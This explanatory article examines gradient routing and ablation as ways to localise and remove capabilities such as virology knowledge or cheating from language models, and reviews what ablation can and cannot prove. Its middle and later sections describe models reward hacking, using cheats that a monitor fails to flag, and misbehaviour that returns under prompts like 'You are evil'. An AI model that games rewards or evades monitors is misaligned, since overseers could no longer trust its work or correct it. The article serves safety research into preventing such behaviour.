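# Localisation and absorption of capabilities in modular neural networks: what ablation shows and what it does not

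## What do localisation, ablation and absorption mean?

Training usually spreads what a neural network learns across the whole network, so nobody can say where a given skill is stored. Some training methods try to confine what the network learns from chosen data, such as texts on virology or attempts to cheat at a task, to a part that developers have set aside. After training, the developers delete that part. If the method works, this removes the unwanted skill and the rest of the network keeps working. The central method in this work is gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*.

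Ablation means deleting part of a network. Training has localised a skill in that part if the skill depended on it and the rest of the network cannot supply it. Absorption is a stronger claim about unlabelled data. Labels for harmful material nearly always miss some of it, and a network that trains on unlabelled virology papers could learn virology in any of its parts. The absorption claim is that most of this learning also happens in the part set aside for virology. Much of the case for these methods depends on this claim, because a developer with complete labels could leave the harmful data out of training (data filtering) and would have far less need of a special module.

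### Parameters, modules and ablation

A neural network is a calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training starts with a forward pass: the network takes in an example, such as a stretch of text, and produces an output, such as a guess at the next word. The loss is a single number for how bad that output was. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, the computer works back from the loss through the calculation and finds the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. The update then moves each parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

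$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a parameter, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small step size called the learning rate. A language model repeats this cycle over millions or billions of words.

A network with two neurons is enough to illustrate most of the important points. Given an input $x$, one neuron computes $m = px$, the other computes $r = qx$, and the network predicts $\hat{y} = am + br$. If the right answer is $y$ and the loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-y)^2$, then the gradient for $b$ is $(\hat{y}-y)\,r$ and the gradient for $q$ is $(\hat{y}-y)\,bx$. The error, $\hat{y}-y$, is a factor in the gradients for all four parameters, so training on an example that the network already predicts well changes each of them only a little.

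A module is any set of parameters that someone marks off from the others. The target module is the one that developers reserve for the capability they may want to remove. Cloud and colleagues created one by adding new neurons to chosen layers of a language model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of the existing network instead. They used a small transformer, the standard design for language models, and set aside 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each block and one of the 32 attention heads, the components that relate one word to others. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept a trained model's parameters fixed and added adapters, which are small sets of new parameters that run alongside the old ones.

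Ablating the target module means deleting its neurons, setting its parameters to zero or switching the adapter off. These are equivalent because the module then contributes nothing. In the two-neuron network, let $m$ be the target module, with parameters $p$ and $a$, and let $r$ be the rest, with parameters $q$ and $b$. Ablation removes $am$ from the prediction, leaving $br$.

### How gradient routing works

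The method needs labels on some of the training data. Forget data are examples of the capability to remove, and retain data are examples of everything worth keeping. For a labelled forget example, the network computes the forward pass and the loss as usual, with the target module and the rest both contributing. In the backward pass, a mask multiplies the gradient at chosen points in the network by a weight, where 1 leaves the gradient unchanged and 0 blocks it. With the right mask, the example updates only the target module's parameters. For an example without a forget label, the mask is normally all ones, so the example may update the whole network. This includes unlabelled forget data, the harmful examples that the labels missed.

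To state the rule exactly, Cloud and colleagues treat the network and its loss as a graph. Each quantity in the calculation is a node, and an edge runs from node $v$ to node $u$ wherever $u$ uses $v$ directly. For each training example $z_i$, the developer gives every edge a weight $\alpha$. Write $D_i(v)$ for the routed derivative of the loss at node $v$ on that example. It equals 1 at the loss itself. At every earlier node it follows from the nodes after it:

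$$D_i(v) = \sum_{u\,:\,v \to u} D_i(u)\;\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}\;\alpha^{i}_{v \to u}$$

The routed derivative at $v$ is a sum over the nodes $u$ that use $v$. Each term is the routed derivative already computed at $u$, multiplied by how strongly $u$ responds to $v$ and by the weight $\alpha$ on the edge between them. With every $\alpha$ at 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. In the two-neuron network, a developer could set $\alpha$ to 0 on the edge from $r$ to $\hat{y}$ for forget examples and leave the other edge weights at 1. The routed derivative at $r$ is then zero, so $q$ does not change, while $p$ still gets its usual gradient, $(\hat{y}-y)\,ax$.

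The code is shorter than the formula. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, Cloud and colleagues need one extra line per layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` is a stop-gradient, which returns the same value but gives it a derivative of zero. The two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask, so the mask doesn't change the forward pass. But the derivative of `x` with respect to `act` is `mask`.

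In practice, developers pick a few layers and use one mask for each class of data, rather than choosing a weight for every edge and every example. Most of the masks in *Gradient Routing* contain only zeros and ones, but the masks for removing knowledge from language models could give the original neurons a negative weight on forget tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The weight went down to −1 in one experiment and −5 × 10⁻⁸ in another. A negative weight pushes those neurons in the direction that raises the loss on the forget tokens, whereas a zero would only stop those tokens from updating them. Some of what looks like localisation could therefore, in principle, be suppression.

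A forget example still trains $b$, which survives ablation, despite the zero on the edge from $r$ to $\hat{y}$. The gradient of $b$, $(\hat{y}-y)\,r$, comes from the output side and never crosses the masked edge. If $x$ came from an earlier layer, the zero would also remove the part of that layer's gradient that runs back through $r$, so the layer's parameters would change as though $r$ had no influence on the output.

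Both problems come from masking the gradient of an activation (a neuron's output). Shilov and colleagues' variant, Selective Gradient Masking, masks the gradients of parameters instead. It computes every gradient as usual, then sets those belonging to the rest of the network to zero before the update. In the two-neuron case, neither $q$ nor $b$ changes. In a transformer, the counterparts of $b$ are the "down-projection" weights, which carry the output of neurons and attention heads back into the main stream of the calculation. Forget data can still update these weights when only activations are masked. The general formula also covers parameter masks if one treats each parameter as a node and masks the edge that leaves it. Cloud and colleagues had already pointed out that parameter masking amounts to a separate learning rate for each parameter on each example.

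In *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler also prefer parameter masks, because these disturb the network less and so permit routing in more layers. However, masking a parameter's gradient does not mask its update in exactly the same way. The popular optimiser Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so it largely undoes any overall change in their size. Ward and colleagues had to take that estimate from the unmasked gradients so that their routing weights kept their effect.

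Neither kind of mask trains the rest of the network to work without the target module, so a network that has always had the module may do badly once it is removed. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned briefly on retain data after ablation. Later work includes practice without the module during training. Shilov and colleagues run labelled retain examples with the target module set to zero, and Ward and colleagues mix in updates with its adapter switched off. These extra steps change the forward pass, but only for the examples that receive them.

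### Localisation, and several meanings of absorption

Localisation is a property of the finished network: the capability depends on the target module, and the rest cannot supply it. In principle, someone who knew nothing of how the training had gone could check both halves of that on the network itself. Absorption is a claim about the training, and it has a counterfactual in it. Had the target module not held the features it did, the unlabelled forget data would have taught the rest of the network more. (A feature, loosely, is something in the input that a part of the network has come to respond to.)

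Localisation and absorption can each occur without the other. If the labels are perfect, every forget example is masked and none of them trains the rest of the network. The capability can then be fully localised without absorption, because there was no unlabelled forget data to absorb. If instead half of the forget data is unlabelled, and the target module learns most but not all of what can be learned from that half, absorption has occurred but localisation is incomplete, because the rest of the network has kept some of the capability.

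The idea comes from Cloud and colleagues, who used it to explain why routing a small part of the relevant data seemed to localise a capability more broadly. Their account has three steps:

1. Routing a limited set of data to a region creates features there that are useful for a wider task.
2. Those features take part in the network's predictions on related data that nobody routed, and so reduce the errors on that data.
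3. Because the errors are smaller, the network does not learn the same features elsewhere.

If developers route a few hundred texts on influenza to a target module, the module learns features for viruses and infection. When the model then trains on an unlabelled paper about herpes, those features already help to predict its words, so little is left for other parameters to learn. Cloud and colleagues add that the effect may reinforce itself, since the unlabelled paper can also strengthen the features that absorbed it.

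The second step only works if the target module is active while the network processes the unlabelled data. Gradient routing differs in this respect from designs such as DEMix, a language model built from separate "experts" in which each text passes through only the expert for its own domain. If an expert on viruses is inactive when the model processes the herpes paper, it cannot reduce the model's error on that paper, and another expert will learn the same material from scratch. *Selective modularity* makes the same point about gates, which turn a module up or down. If a module's gate is at zero on harmful data, the module does not contribute to the prediction, and the rest of the network learns to predict that data without it.

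The meaning of "absorption" has changed since then. The glossary of *Selective modularity* defines it as occurring when a feature that already exists in a model prevents an update from creating a second representation of that feature. This definition is simpler than the three steps, but it leaves the cause open. The update might create no second copy because the error was small, or because most of the update went to the existing feature. Absorption in this sense is also hard to measure, because one would have to be able to recognise a second copy of a feature. The agenda lists as an open question whether routing changes a network's internal structure or only selects among equivalent ways of representing the same thing.

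Shilov and colleagues emphasise that unlabelled forget examples mostly update the target module, even when no mask forces them to. They present this as the mechanism that Cloud and colleagues conjectured, which is not quite right. Cloud and colleagues suggested that the rest of the network fails to learn because there is less error to learn from, and did not directly address how an update divides between parts of the network.

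Ward and colleagues study models that can earn reward by cheating, with a monitor that flags only some kinds of cheating, so the unflagged cheating serves as unlabelled forget data. They define absorption solely by how each update is divided between the target module and the rest of the network. Absorption occurs when a smaller share goes to the rest of the network because the update strengthens features in the module instead of making new ones outside it. If the update is smaller everywhere because the module already makes the cheating likely, they count that separately as inoculation. They also list a third possibility, found only in reinforcement learning, that one kind of cheating may keep the model from ever trying another.

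Alex Cloud is an author of all four works, so the change in definition is more a refinement of one idea than a dispute between schools. It still matters, because the 2026 paper classes error reduction, which is central to the 2024 account, as inoculation rather than absorption. Below, "absorption in the broad sense" means the three-step version, and "absorption in the narrow sense" means the share-of-the-update version.

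The two-neuron network shows the difference between them. The neurons' outputs are fixed, only $a$ and $b$ train, and the network trains on one unlabelled forget example whose right answer is 1. The rest's share is the size of the gradient for $b$ divided by the sum of the sizes of both gradients. The last column gives the network's prediction after training on the example until the loss reaches zero and then ablating the target module.

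| State when the example arrives | Error | Gradient for $a$ | Gradient for $b$ | Rest's share | Prediction after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The module has learned nothing ($m=r=1$, $a=b=0$) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| The module already predicts most of the answer ($m=r=1$, $a=0.8$, $b=0$) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| The module's neuron responds strongly but predicts nothing yet ($m=3$, $r=1$, $a=b=0$) | −1 | −3 | −1 | 1/4 | 0.1 |

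The second row is a clear case of absorption in the broad sense. The module takes part in the prediction, the error falls, and the rest of the network learns a fifth of what it would have learned otherwise. This is inoculation rather than absorption in the narrow sense, because the update is smaller but still divides evenly between the two. The third row is absorption in the narrow sense, because the error stays at its full size and three quarters of the update goes to the module.

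In the third row, the first gradient for $b$ is −1, as in the first row, so a smaller share does not by itself mean that the rest learns less from a given update. The rest ends up with less because $a$ moves three times as fast and reduces the error sooner. Narrow absorption in one update thus becomes error reduction for the next, and the two will be harder to distinguish in a real training run than in a table. The second and third rows both end with an ablated prediction of 0.1, so someone who looked only at the ablated network could not tell which of these two cases had occurred.

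Neither sense is related to "feature absorption" in sparse autoencoders (tools that break a network's activations down into separate features) or to "routing absorption". *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) uses the latter term for a model adapting to whatever attention mask it trains with, so that a learned mask gains little over a random one.

### Capabilities and dispositions

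Developers may want to localise something a network can do or something it tends to do. Cloud and colleagues call the first a capability and the second a disposition. A capability is processing that a behaviour requires. For a program that walks to red tiles on a grid, this includes detecting the red tile and working out the shortest path to it. A disposition is processing that requires no further skill but determines what the program does, such as choosing the path to a red tile over the path to a blue one when given both.

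Cloud and colleagues expect capabilities and dispositions to be difficult to remove for different reasons. Capabilities are hard to localise because they overlap. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills, so no module can hold the hacker's skills without also holding many of the researcher's. Once a capability has actually been removed, though, developers can keep training the rest of the model without much worry. Cloud and colleagues guess that the opposite is true of dispositions. The inclination to attack systems might separate easily from the skill of doing so, but after ablation the remaining parts must handle situations that the deleted module used to govern, without having been trained for them. Further training to fix this could bring the disposition back. They acknowledge that both claims are speculative.

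Localisation can mean different things depending on whether an experiment targets knowledge or a tendency. Shilov and colleagues try to remove knowledge, of biology for instance, so it makes sense to ask whether the rest of the network can supply it. Ward and colleagues mostly target a tendency. In their main reinforcement-learning experiment, the frozen base model already cheated occasionally before the adapters were trained, and ablating an adapter cannot remove knowledge stored in the base model. Success in that experiment means that the ablated model does not tend to cheat, which is a weaker condition than being unable to cheat.

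Cloud and colleagues call their definitions of localisation and absorption informal. In *Selective modularity*, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler write that they are not sure how to measure either one, or whether distinguishing between them helps in designing better methods.

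## Why does removing a behaviour by ablation not show absorption?

Most reports on gradient routing include some version of the same result. The trained network has an unwanted behaviour, the developers delete the target module, and the behaviour disappears. It is tempting to conclude that the module absorbed what the rest of the network would otherwise have learned from unlabelled data. But that conclusion needs a good deal more than the result provides. Written out, the argument runs:

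1. Before ablation the network shows the behaviour, and after ablation it does not.
2. The damage is specific: ablation hurts this behaviour far more than it hurts the network in general.
3. The rest of the network holds no hidden copy of the capability that could easily come back.
4. The training data included unlabelled forget data, and enough of it to teach the rest of the network the behaviour.
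5. The rest of the network learned less from that data than it would have if the module had lacked the relevant features.

Ablation establishes only the first line. Localisation also requires the second and third. Absorption depends on the last two, which nobody can settle from the finished network alone, because one is about what the training data contained and the other is about a training run that never took place.

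### Complete labels leave nothing to absorb

When every forget example is labelled, the masks alone can explain a clean removal, so the removal is not evidence of absorption. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares its own prompting method with GRAFT, the adapter method of Ward and colleagues, using the same 5,000 training examples for both. Harmful examples updated only GRAFT's forget adapter. With that adapter removed, the model gave believable dangerous advice in at most 2.5% of answers, even to prompts from an automated search for ways to bring the bad behaviour back. This is strong evidence of removal but not of absorption, because every harmful example was labelled. The paper notes that it did not test the situation GRAFT was built for, in which some harmful examples are unlabelled.

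Leaving a few texts unlabelled is not enough to show absorption. If a thousand texts teach a skill and ten of them are unlabelled, the ablated network may lack the skill because the module absorbed those ten texts, or because ten texts were never enough to teach it. To tell these apart, one has to know what the unlabelled texts would have taught a network without the module. It also helps to ablate a control trained without routing. In one of Ward and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, this control cheated about as rarely after ablation as the routed model did.

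### The virology experiment

Cloud and colleagues' virology experiment comes closer to testing absorption, because most of its virology data was in effect unlabelled. They trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To make sure the training data included some virology, they added about half of the forget set from WMDP-bio, a benchmark for hazardous biological knowledge.

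The labels were 20 tokens, including "RNA", "herpes", "influenza", "cell" and "vaccine". For those tokens, the masks directed learning in the first eight of the model's 20 layers to 80 neurons per layer, or 640 in all. The rule did not depend on context, so "cell" counted as virology even in a text about prisons, and unlisted words such as "capsid" or "outbreak" could update the whole network even in a virology paper. The third column below gives the losses after deleting the 640 neurons, and the last column gives the losses after two further rounds of training.

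| Text | Loss before ablation | Loss after ablation | Loss after fine-tuning and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A rise of 1.687 nats on virology text means that the model gave the correct next token, on (geometric) average, less than a fifth of the probability it had given before. On general text, the probability fell to about a seventh of its previous value. Ablation therefore harmed general prediction more than virology prediction, but someone who had measured only the virology loss would have reported a large and successful removal.

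Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned the ablated model on general text for 32 steps to repair the damage, without letting the deleted neurons relearn anything. Next, they tested relearning by training the model on two virology texts for 20 steps and recording the lowest loss it reached. The damage was greater on virology than on general text only after this second round of training. By the table's figures, the two rounds undid about 98% of the damage to general text and about 89% of the damage to virology. The evidence for localisation is the difference between the damage that remained, 0.182 nats on virology and 0.032 on general text.

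Ablation raised the loss on virology by 0.171 nats even when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed words out of the calculation. Nearly all of the effect remains, so reluctance to produce those words cannot explain most of it. This figure bears more directly on absorption than anything else in the table. No mask kept words like "capsid" out of the rest of the network, yet deleting the module made the model worse at predicting them. Cloud and colleagues count this as evidence for absorption.

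Other explanations also fit this result. The target neurons sit in early layers, so later layers may have learned the facts about capsids but still depend on the module to detect that a text concerns viruses. Deletion would then hurt the prediction of "capsid" even if the rest of the network had learned plenty from unlabelled virology. Or performance on specialised text may simply recover more slowly than on general text after any large damage to the network, especially if the retraining uses mostly general text. A no-routing control would help test the second possibility. Cloud and colleagues ran one for a much smaller model trained on children's stories and found that deleting the unrouted neurons did almost no harm. They report no such control for the virology model.

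### The dispute over the relearning test

In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that the two rounds of training were not comparable. The general round used many different texts, while the virology round repeated the same two. A gap in the final losses might therefore show only that the experimenters tried less hard to restore virology.

The mismatch was larger than the reader supposed. The appendix to Cloud and colleagues' paper gives 32 steps of 128 general-text sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. That is 4,096 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens, against two virology texts. The reader had assumed 32 different general texts.

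The researchers accepted the criticism. They said they had seen the general round as a way to restore the model's coherence after ablation, and had noticed that it improved virology as well as general text. They then replaced the test with one that retrains the ablated model on its original training mixture, which includes some of the virology set, and repeated this 12 times with different data. General loss returned almost to its old value. Virology loss stayed about 0.1 nats above its old value, or roughly 10% less probability on the correct token.

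They argued that the two losses should recover at about the same rate if the ablation had removed nothing in particular. The rerun answers the complaint about two repeated texts, and a smaller gap remained. But the equal-rate assumption isn't obviously right. If virology made up only a small part of the mixture, the network would have had far more practice at general prediction, which might therefore have recovered first no matter what the experimenters had deleted. The researchers claimed only that localisation followed by ablation had an effect, and the rerun moderately supports that claim. It doesn't show how much virology the rest of the network would have learned without the module, because it still includes no comparison with a network trained without it.

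### Backups and counterweights

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, had found limits to ablation before gradient routing existed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model with values from other prompts. They then measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the model's original answer. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed considerably more after they disabled layer 18. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for backups to develop.

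McGrath and colleagues described these first examples as largely anecdotal before giving a fuller analysis. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then studied individual attention heads across the full range of text that models train on. They found the same kind of compensation, which they call self-repair, but it was imperfect and noisy.

For gradient routing, self-repair makes a failed ablation hard to interpret. If the behaviour survives, the module may still have produced all of it in the intact network, and another part may have taken over only after the module was removed. Self-repair also means that inspecting the intact network can miss a copy of the behaviour outside the module. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a well-studied case. GPT-2 small, an early language model, can complete "Mary and John went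 to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of this behaviour. The model favours the right name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as one would expect from adding up their separate effects.

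Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part as long as one measures each part only in the intact network. Their remedy is to measure every candidate $u$ twice, with the primary set $S$ present and with it removed:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the model's output scores from ablating $u$ alone, $\delta z_{u\mid S}$ is the change from ablating $u$ after ablating $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. A backup scores high because ablating it changes the output little while $S$ is intact but a lot once $S$ is ablated. An irrelevant part scores about zero. This ranking achieved 0.941 at identifying the eight backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact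 network.

They also checked that the backups respond to the loss of those three heads rather than to damage in general. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the real set in depth and in how much harm their removal did. Removing these sets exposed the backups with an average score of only 0.40, no better than chance. The virology experiment has no such comparison. One way to make it would be to delete other neurons until general loss had risen by the same 1.939 nats, then repeat the fine-tuning and the relearning test.

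Not everything that looks like a backup is one, though. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is usually the release of a force that was there all along. They gave four language models statements to judge true or false, and found in each model one or two neurons that carried just over half of the judgement. Rather than delete these core neurons, they turned their signal down by degrees, from normal ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to reversed ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution $E_r$ of a later unit $r$ then followed a straight line:

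$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The first term is what the unit contributes regardless of the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it reacts to the core's signal. Of the 81 later units examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the core in the intact model and opposes it less as the core weakens. A single deletion gives only one point on the line, so it cannot distinguish such a unit from a backup that switches on. The evidence comes mostly from one kind of task, and from units chosen for their links to words about truth, so it does not show that dormant backups are rare in general.

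Suppose a module adds 1.5 to a prediction and a later neuron subtracts a third of the module's output, giving a prediction of 1. Deleting the module removes both contributions, so the prediction falls by 1 rather than 1.5. Another part of the network seems to have made up the missing 0.5, but there is no second copy of the skill.

Now suppose that the rest of the network subtracts 0.5 regardless of the module's output. Deleting the module leaves that subtraction in place, so the prediction drops to −0.5. If the right answer is 1, the ablated network does worse than one that has learned nothing, and a large loss after ablation would overstate how much knowledge was removed. Cloud and colleagues worried about this "internal tug of war" in their language models, where negative mask weights could train the original neurons to make routed tokens less likely while the new neurons made them more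 likely.

Their preliminary measurements gave some evidence against this kind of suppression, which should hurt the routed tokens most. Compared with a model that had never trained on the forget data, the routed models did better on routed tokens and worse on the other tokens in forget texts. Missing knowledge of the forget data cannot explain why they did worse than a model that never had that knowledge, so part of the loss on the other tokens was probably general damage.

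### Where knowledge is and where an intervention works

Self-repair concerns what the rest of a network does after a deletion. Separate research casts doubt on whether a successful intervention tells us where knowledge was stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completes correctly. For each fact they first ran causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a sentence ("Paris"), restores the model's original internal state at one place, and measures how far the right answer comes back. They then edited the weights at various layers to replace the fact with a false one.

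Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work best where causal tracing located a fact, although they should have if the fact were stored there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for the editing method, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). Average editing scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, including one that erases a fact. Only a variant built to resemble causal tracing showed a relationship, and even there the choice of layer was the much better predictor.

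They note more broadly that many studies had changed a component, seen the behaviour change as expected, and taken this as confirmation of localisation. Such a test does not establish that the component was the only place where the intervention would have worked, or the best one. The same holds for ablating a target module. Gradient routing has an advantage over causal tracing because the developers choose the module in advance and direct the learning towards it, which gives them a reason independent of the ablation to expect the capability there. But that reason applies only to the labelled data. The masks do not determine where learning from the unlabelled data occurs, which is the question at issue.

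In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a component can look decisive because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if its own parameters hold little of the skill. To find the parameters that do hold it, they copy weights, one component at a time, into a base model from a version of that model further trained to follow instructions. They keep the input fixed and check whether an internal state associated with following the instruction reappears. Their results suggest that early components supply the signal, attention heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into a response.

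Deleting a component that routes the signal would stop the model from following instructions but leave most of the relevant weights intact. A target module could be such a component if training on unlabelled forget data had made the surrounding layers depend on it. The network would then pass the ablation test even though the rest of it still contained much of what the developers wanted to remove.

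### Relearning after pruning

One can look for such leftovers by training the network again and measuring how fast the capability returns. Lo and colleagues (2024) found that models can very quickly relearn a concept after it has been removed by pruning, which deletes parts of a finished network. Cloud and colleagues, who cite this result, suggest that this may be because it is so hard to identify, after training, exactly which parts of a network carry out a task. Pruning can remove enough of these parts to make the network fail at the task without removing all of them.

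Gradient routing is partly an attempt to avoid this problem by choosing where a capability goes before the network learns it. Whether it succeeds in a given case depends on the unlabelled data, because neurons outside the module may have learned parts of the capability from that data.

Relearning speed is an indirect measure, and the soundness of the test is itself open to question. A network may relearn virology quickly because the old knowledge survived in a disconnected form, or because its training in cell biology makes related subjects easier to learn. Comparing it with a network that was never trained on virology would help to separate the two explanations. If the ablated network relearned no faster, that would be good evidence that the rest of the network holds no usable copy of the knowledge. It would be evidence of absorption only if the training data had also contained enough unlabelled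 virology for the rest of the network to learn the subject without the module.

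## How can training keep a capability out of the rest of the network?

How much the rest of the network learns from unlabelled forget data depends on how many such examples it trains on, how large an update each one causes, and how much of that update falls outside the target module. According to Ward and colleagues, pre-empted exploration could reduce the number of examples, inoculation could reduce the size of each update, and absorption in the narrow sense could reduce the share that falls outside the target module.

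In supervised training the model learns from a fixed set of examples, so only inoculation and narrow absorption can operate. All three mechanisms can operate in reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own examples by trial and error. An ablation can also look successful even without routing, because parallel parts of a network may divide a capability between them, or the rest of the network may learn to counteract the module.

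### Pre-empted exploration

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. The update cannot reinforce a kind of cheating that the model never tries. Ward and colleagues use a variant called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same task. The size of the update depends on the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

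Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task. One is a cheat that the monitor cannot detect, which earns a reward of 1, and the other 15 earn nothing. The cheat's advantage is about 3.9. If the model has already learned a cheat that the monitor does detect, and uses it in 12 of the other 15 attempts for the same reward, the undetected cheat's advantage falls to about 0.5, because it does little better than the average attempt. The model is also less likely to try the undetected cheat, since it uses the one it already knows in most of its attempts.

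GRAFT, the adapter method of Ward and colleagues, weakens this effect by averaging over unflagged attempts only. In the example, that raises the undetected cheat's advantage to about 1.9, still half its original value. If the monitor flags all 15 other attempts, the advantage falls to zero, because the undetected cheat is then the only attempt in the average.

Pre-emption doesn't depend on where learning happens, so it could occur in a network with no modules. Ward and colleagues credit it for the absence of undetectable cheating in their main experiment. The protection may end if developers delete the module and then continue training with the same flawed reward, because the model can no longer use the familiar cheat and may discover the undetectable one. Pre-emption can also keep the model from learning honest solutions, because if every attempt is a cheat, the model never gets a reward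 for doing the task properly.

### Inoculation

When a language model trains on a token to which it gave probability $\pi$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's score has size $1-\pi$, so more probable tokens produce smaller updates. If the target module raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.01 to 0.9, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and the update to the rest of the network shrinks accordingly.

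The name comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and leave it out afterwards. The instruction already makes bad answers likely, so the model has less to learn from them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as "explaining away" and measures how much of a response the instruction accounts for:

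$$A = \log\frac{P_{\text{with}}}{P_{\text{without}}}$$

Before training, the model produces the response with probability $P_{\text{with}}$ when the instruction is present and $P_{\text{without}}$ when it is absent. Training with the instruction reduces the implied reward for the response by an amount proportional to $A$. A target module can serve the same role as the instruction, but it must learn the behaviour during training.

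*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect directly. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on answers from an "evil" persona and scored its later answers for evil from 0 to 100. The model scored 91.7 after ordinary training and 31.6 after training with inoculation prompts. The prompts lowered the loss on the evil answers and brought the gradient close to zero along the model's "evil" direction, which is the difference between its average internal states on evil and non-evil answers.

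This fits the idea of inoculation but does not fully explain the protection, because inoculation prompts still protected the model when Grant and colleagues removed that component of the gradient entirely.

Inoculated models also seem to learn behaviour that they don't show by default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code with an inoculating instruction rarely misbehaved by default, but the prompt "You are evil" readily brought the misbehaviour back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts tend to bring a behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. That result is correlational and covers only two behaviours in one family of models.

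Grant and colleagues found that neutral or random prompts gave almost no protection, so these models were not simply linking the behaviour to whatever cue was present. Still, a skill could similarly stay hidden in the rest of a modular network if that part came to depend on a signal from the target module.

### Narrow absorption and two toy models

Narrow absorption requires the module to attract a larger share of each unlabelled update than it otherwise would. For this effect to build up over training, those updates must also strengthen the features that attract them. *Selective modularity* lists as an open question whether this happens. Two toy models, devised here as illustrations and not taken from published results, show what difference this reinforcement would make.

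In each model, the target module outputs $f$, the rest of the network outputs $r$, and the network's prediction is $r+f$. The right answer is always 1, so the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(r+f-1)^2$. A fraction $p$ of the examples are labelled and update only the module, while the others update both parts. Training uses small steps of plain gradient descent and continues until the loss is zero. Ablating the module then leaves $r$ as the network's prediction.

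**The additive model.** Here $r$ and $f$ are themselves the parameters, and both start at 0. Write $e = 1-r-f$ for the remaining error. Every example pushes $f$ up in proportion to $e$, but only unlabelled examples do the same to $r$. Averaged over many examples, this gives:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = e, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = (1-p)\,e$$

So $r$ always grows $1-p$ times as fast as $f$, and $r=(1-p)f$ throughout training. Combining this with $r+f=1$ at the end gives:

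$$f = \frac{1}{2-p}, \qquad r = \frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

The rest of the network ends at 1/2 if no examples have labels, at 1/3 if half do and at 0.09 if nine tenths do. With data filtering, a whole network would reach 1 given enough unlabelled examples. The module protects the rest even though it never receives more than half of an unlabelled update. This is absorption in the broad sense, but it happens purely by inoculation: the labelled examples reduce the error, which leaves less for the rest to learn.

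**The product model.** Now each part is the product of two factors, $f=v_1v_2$ and $r=u_1u_2$, and all four factors start at 0.1. The gradient for $v_1$ has size $e\,v_2$, so the stronger one factor is, the faster the other grows. The two factors of each part start equal and receive equal updates, so they stay equal, and one can write $v$ for both factors of the module and $u$ for both factors of the rest:

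$$\frac{dv}{dt} = e\,v, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = (1-p)\,e\,u$$

Growth is now proportional to current size, as with compound interest. The logarithm of $u$ rises $1-p$ times as fast as the logarithm of $v$. Since $r$ and $f$ both start at 0.01, it follows that:

$$\frac{r}{0.01} = \left(\frac{f}{0.01}\right)^{1-p}$$

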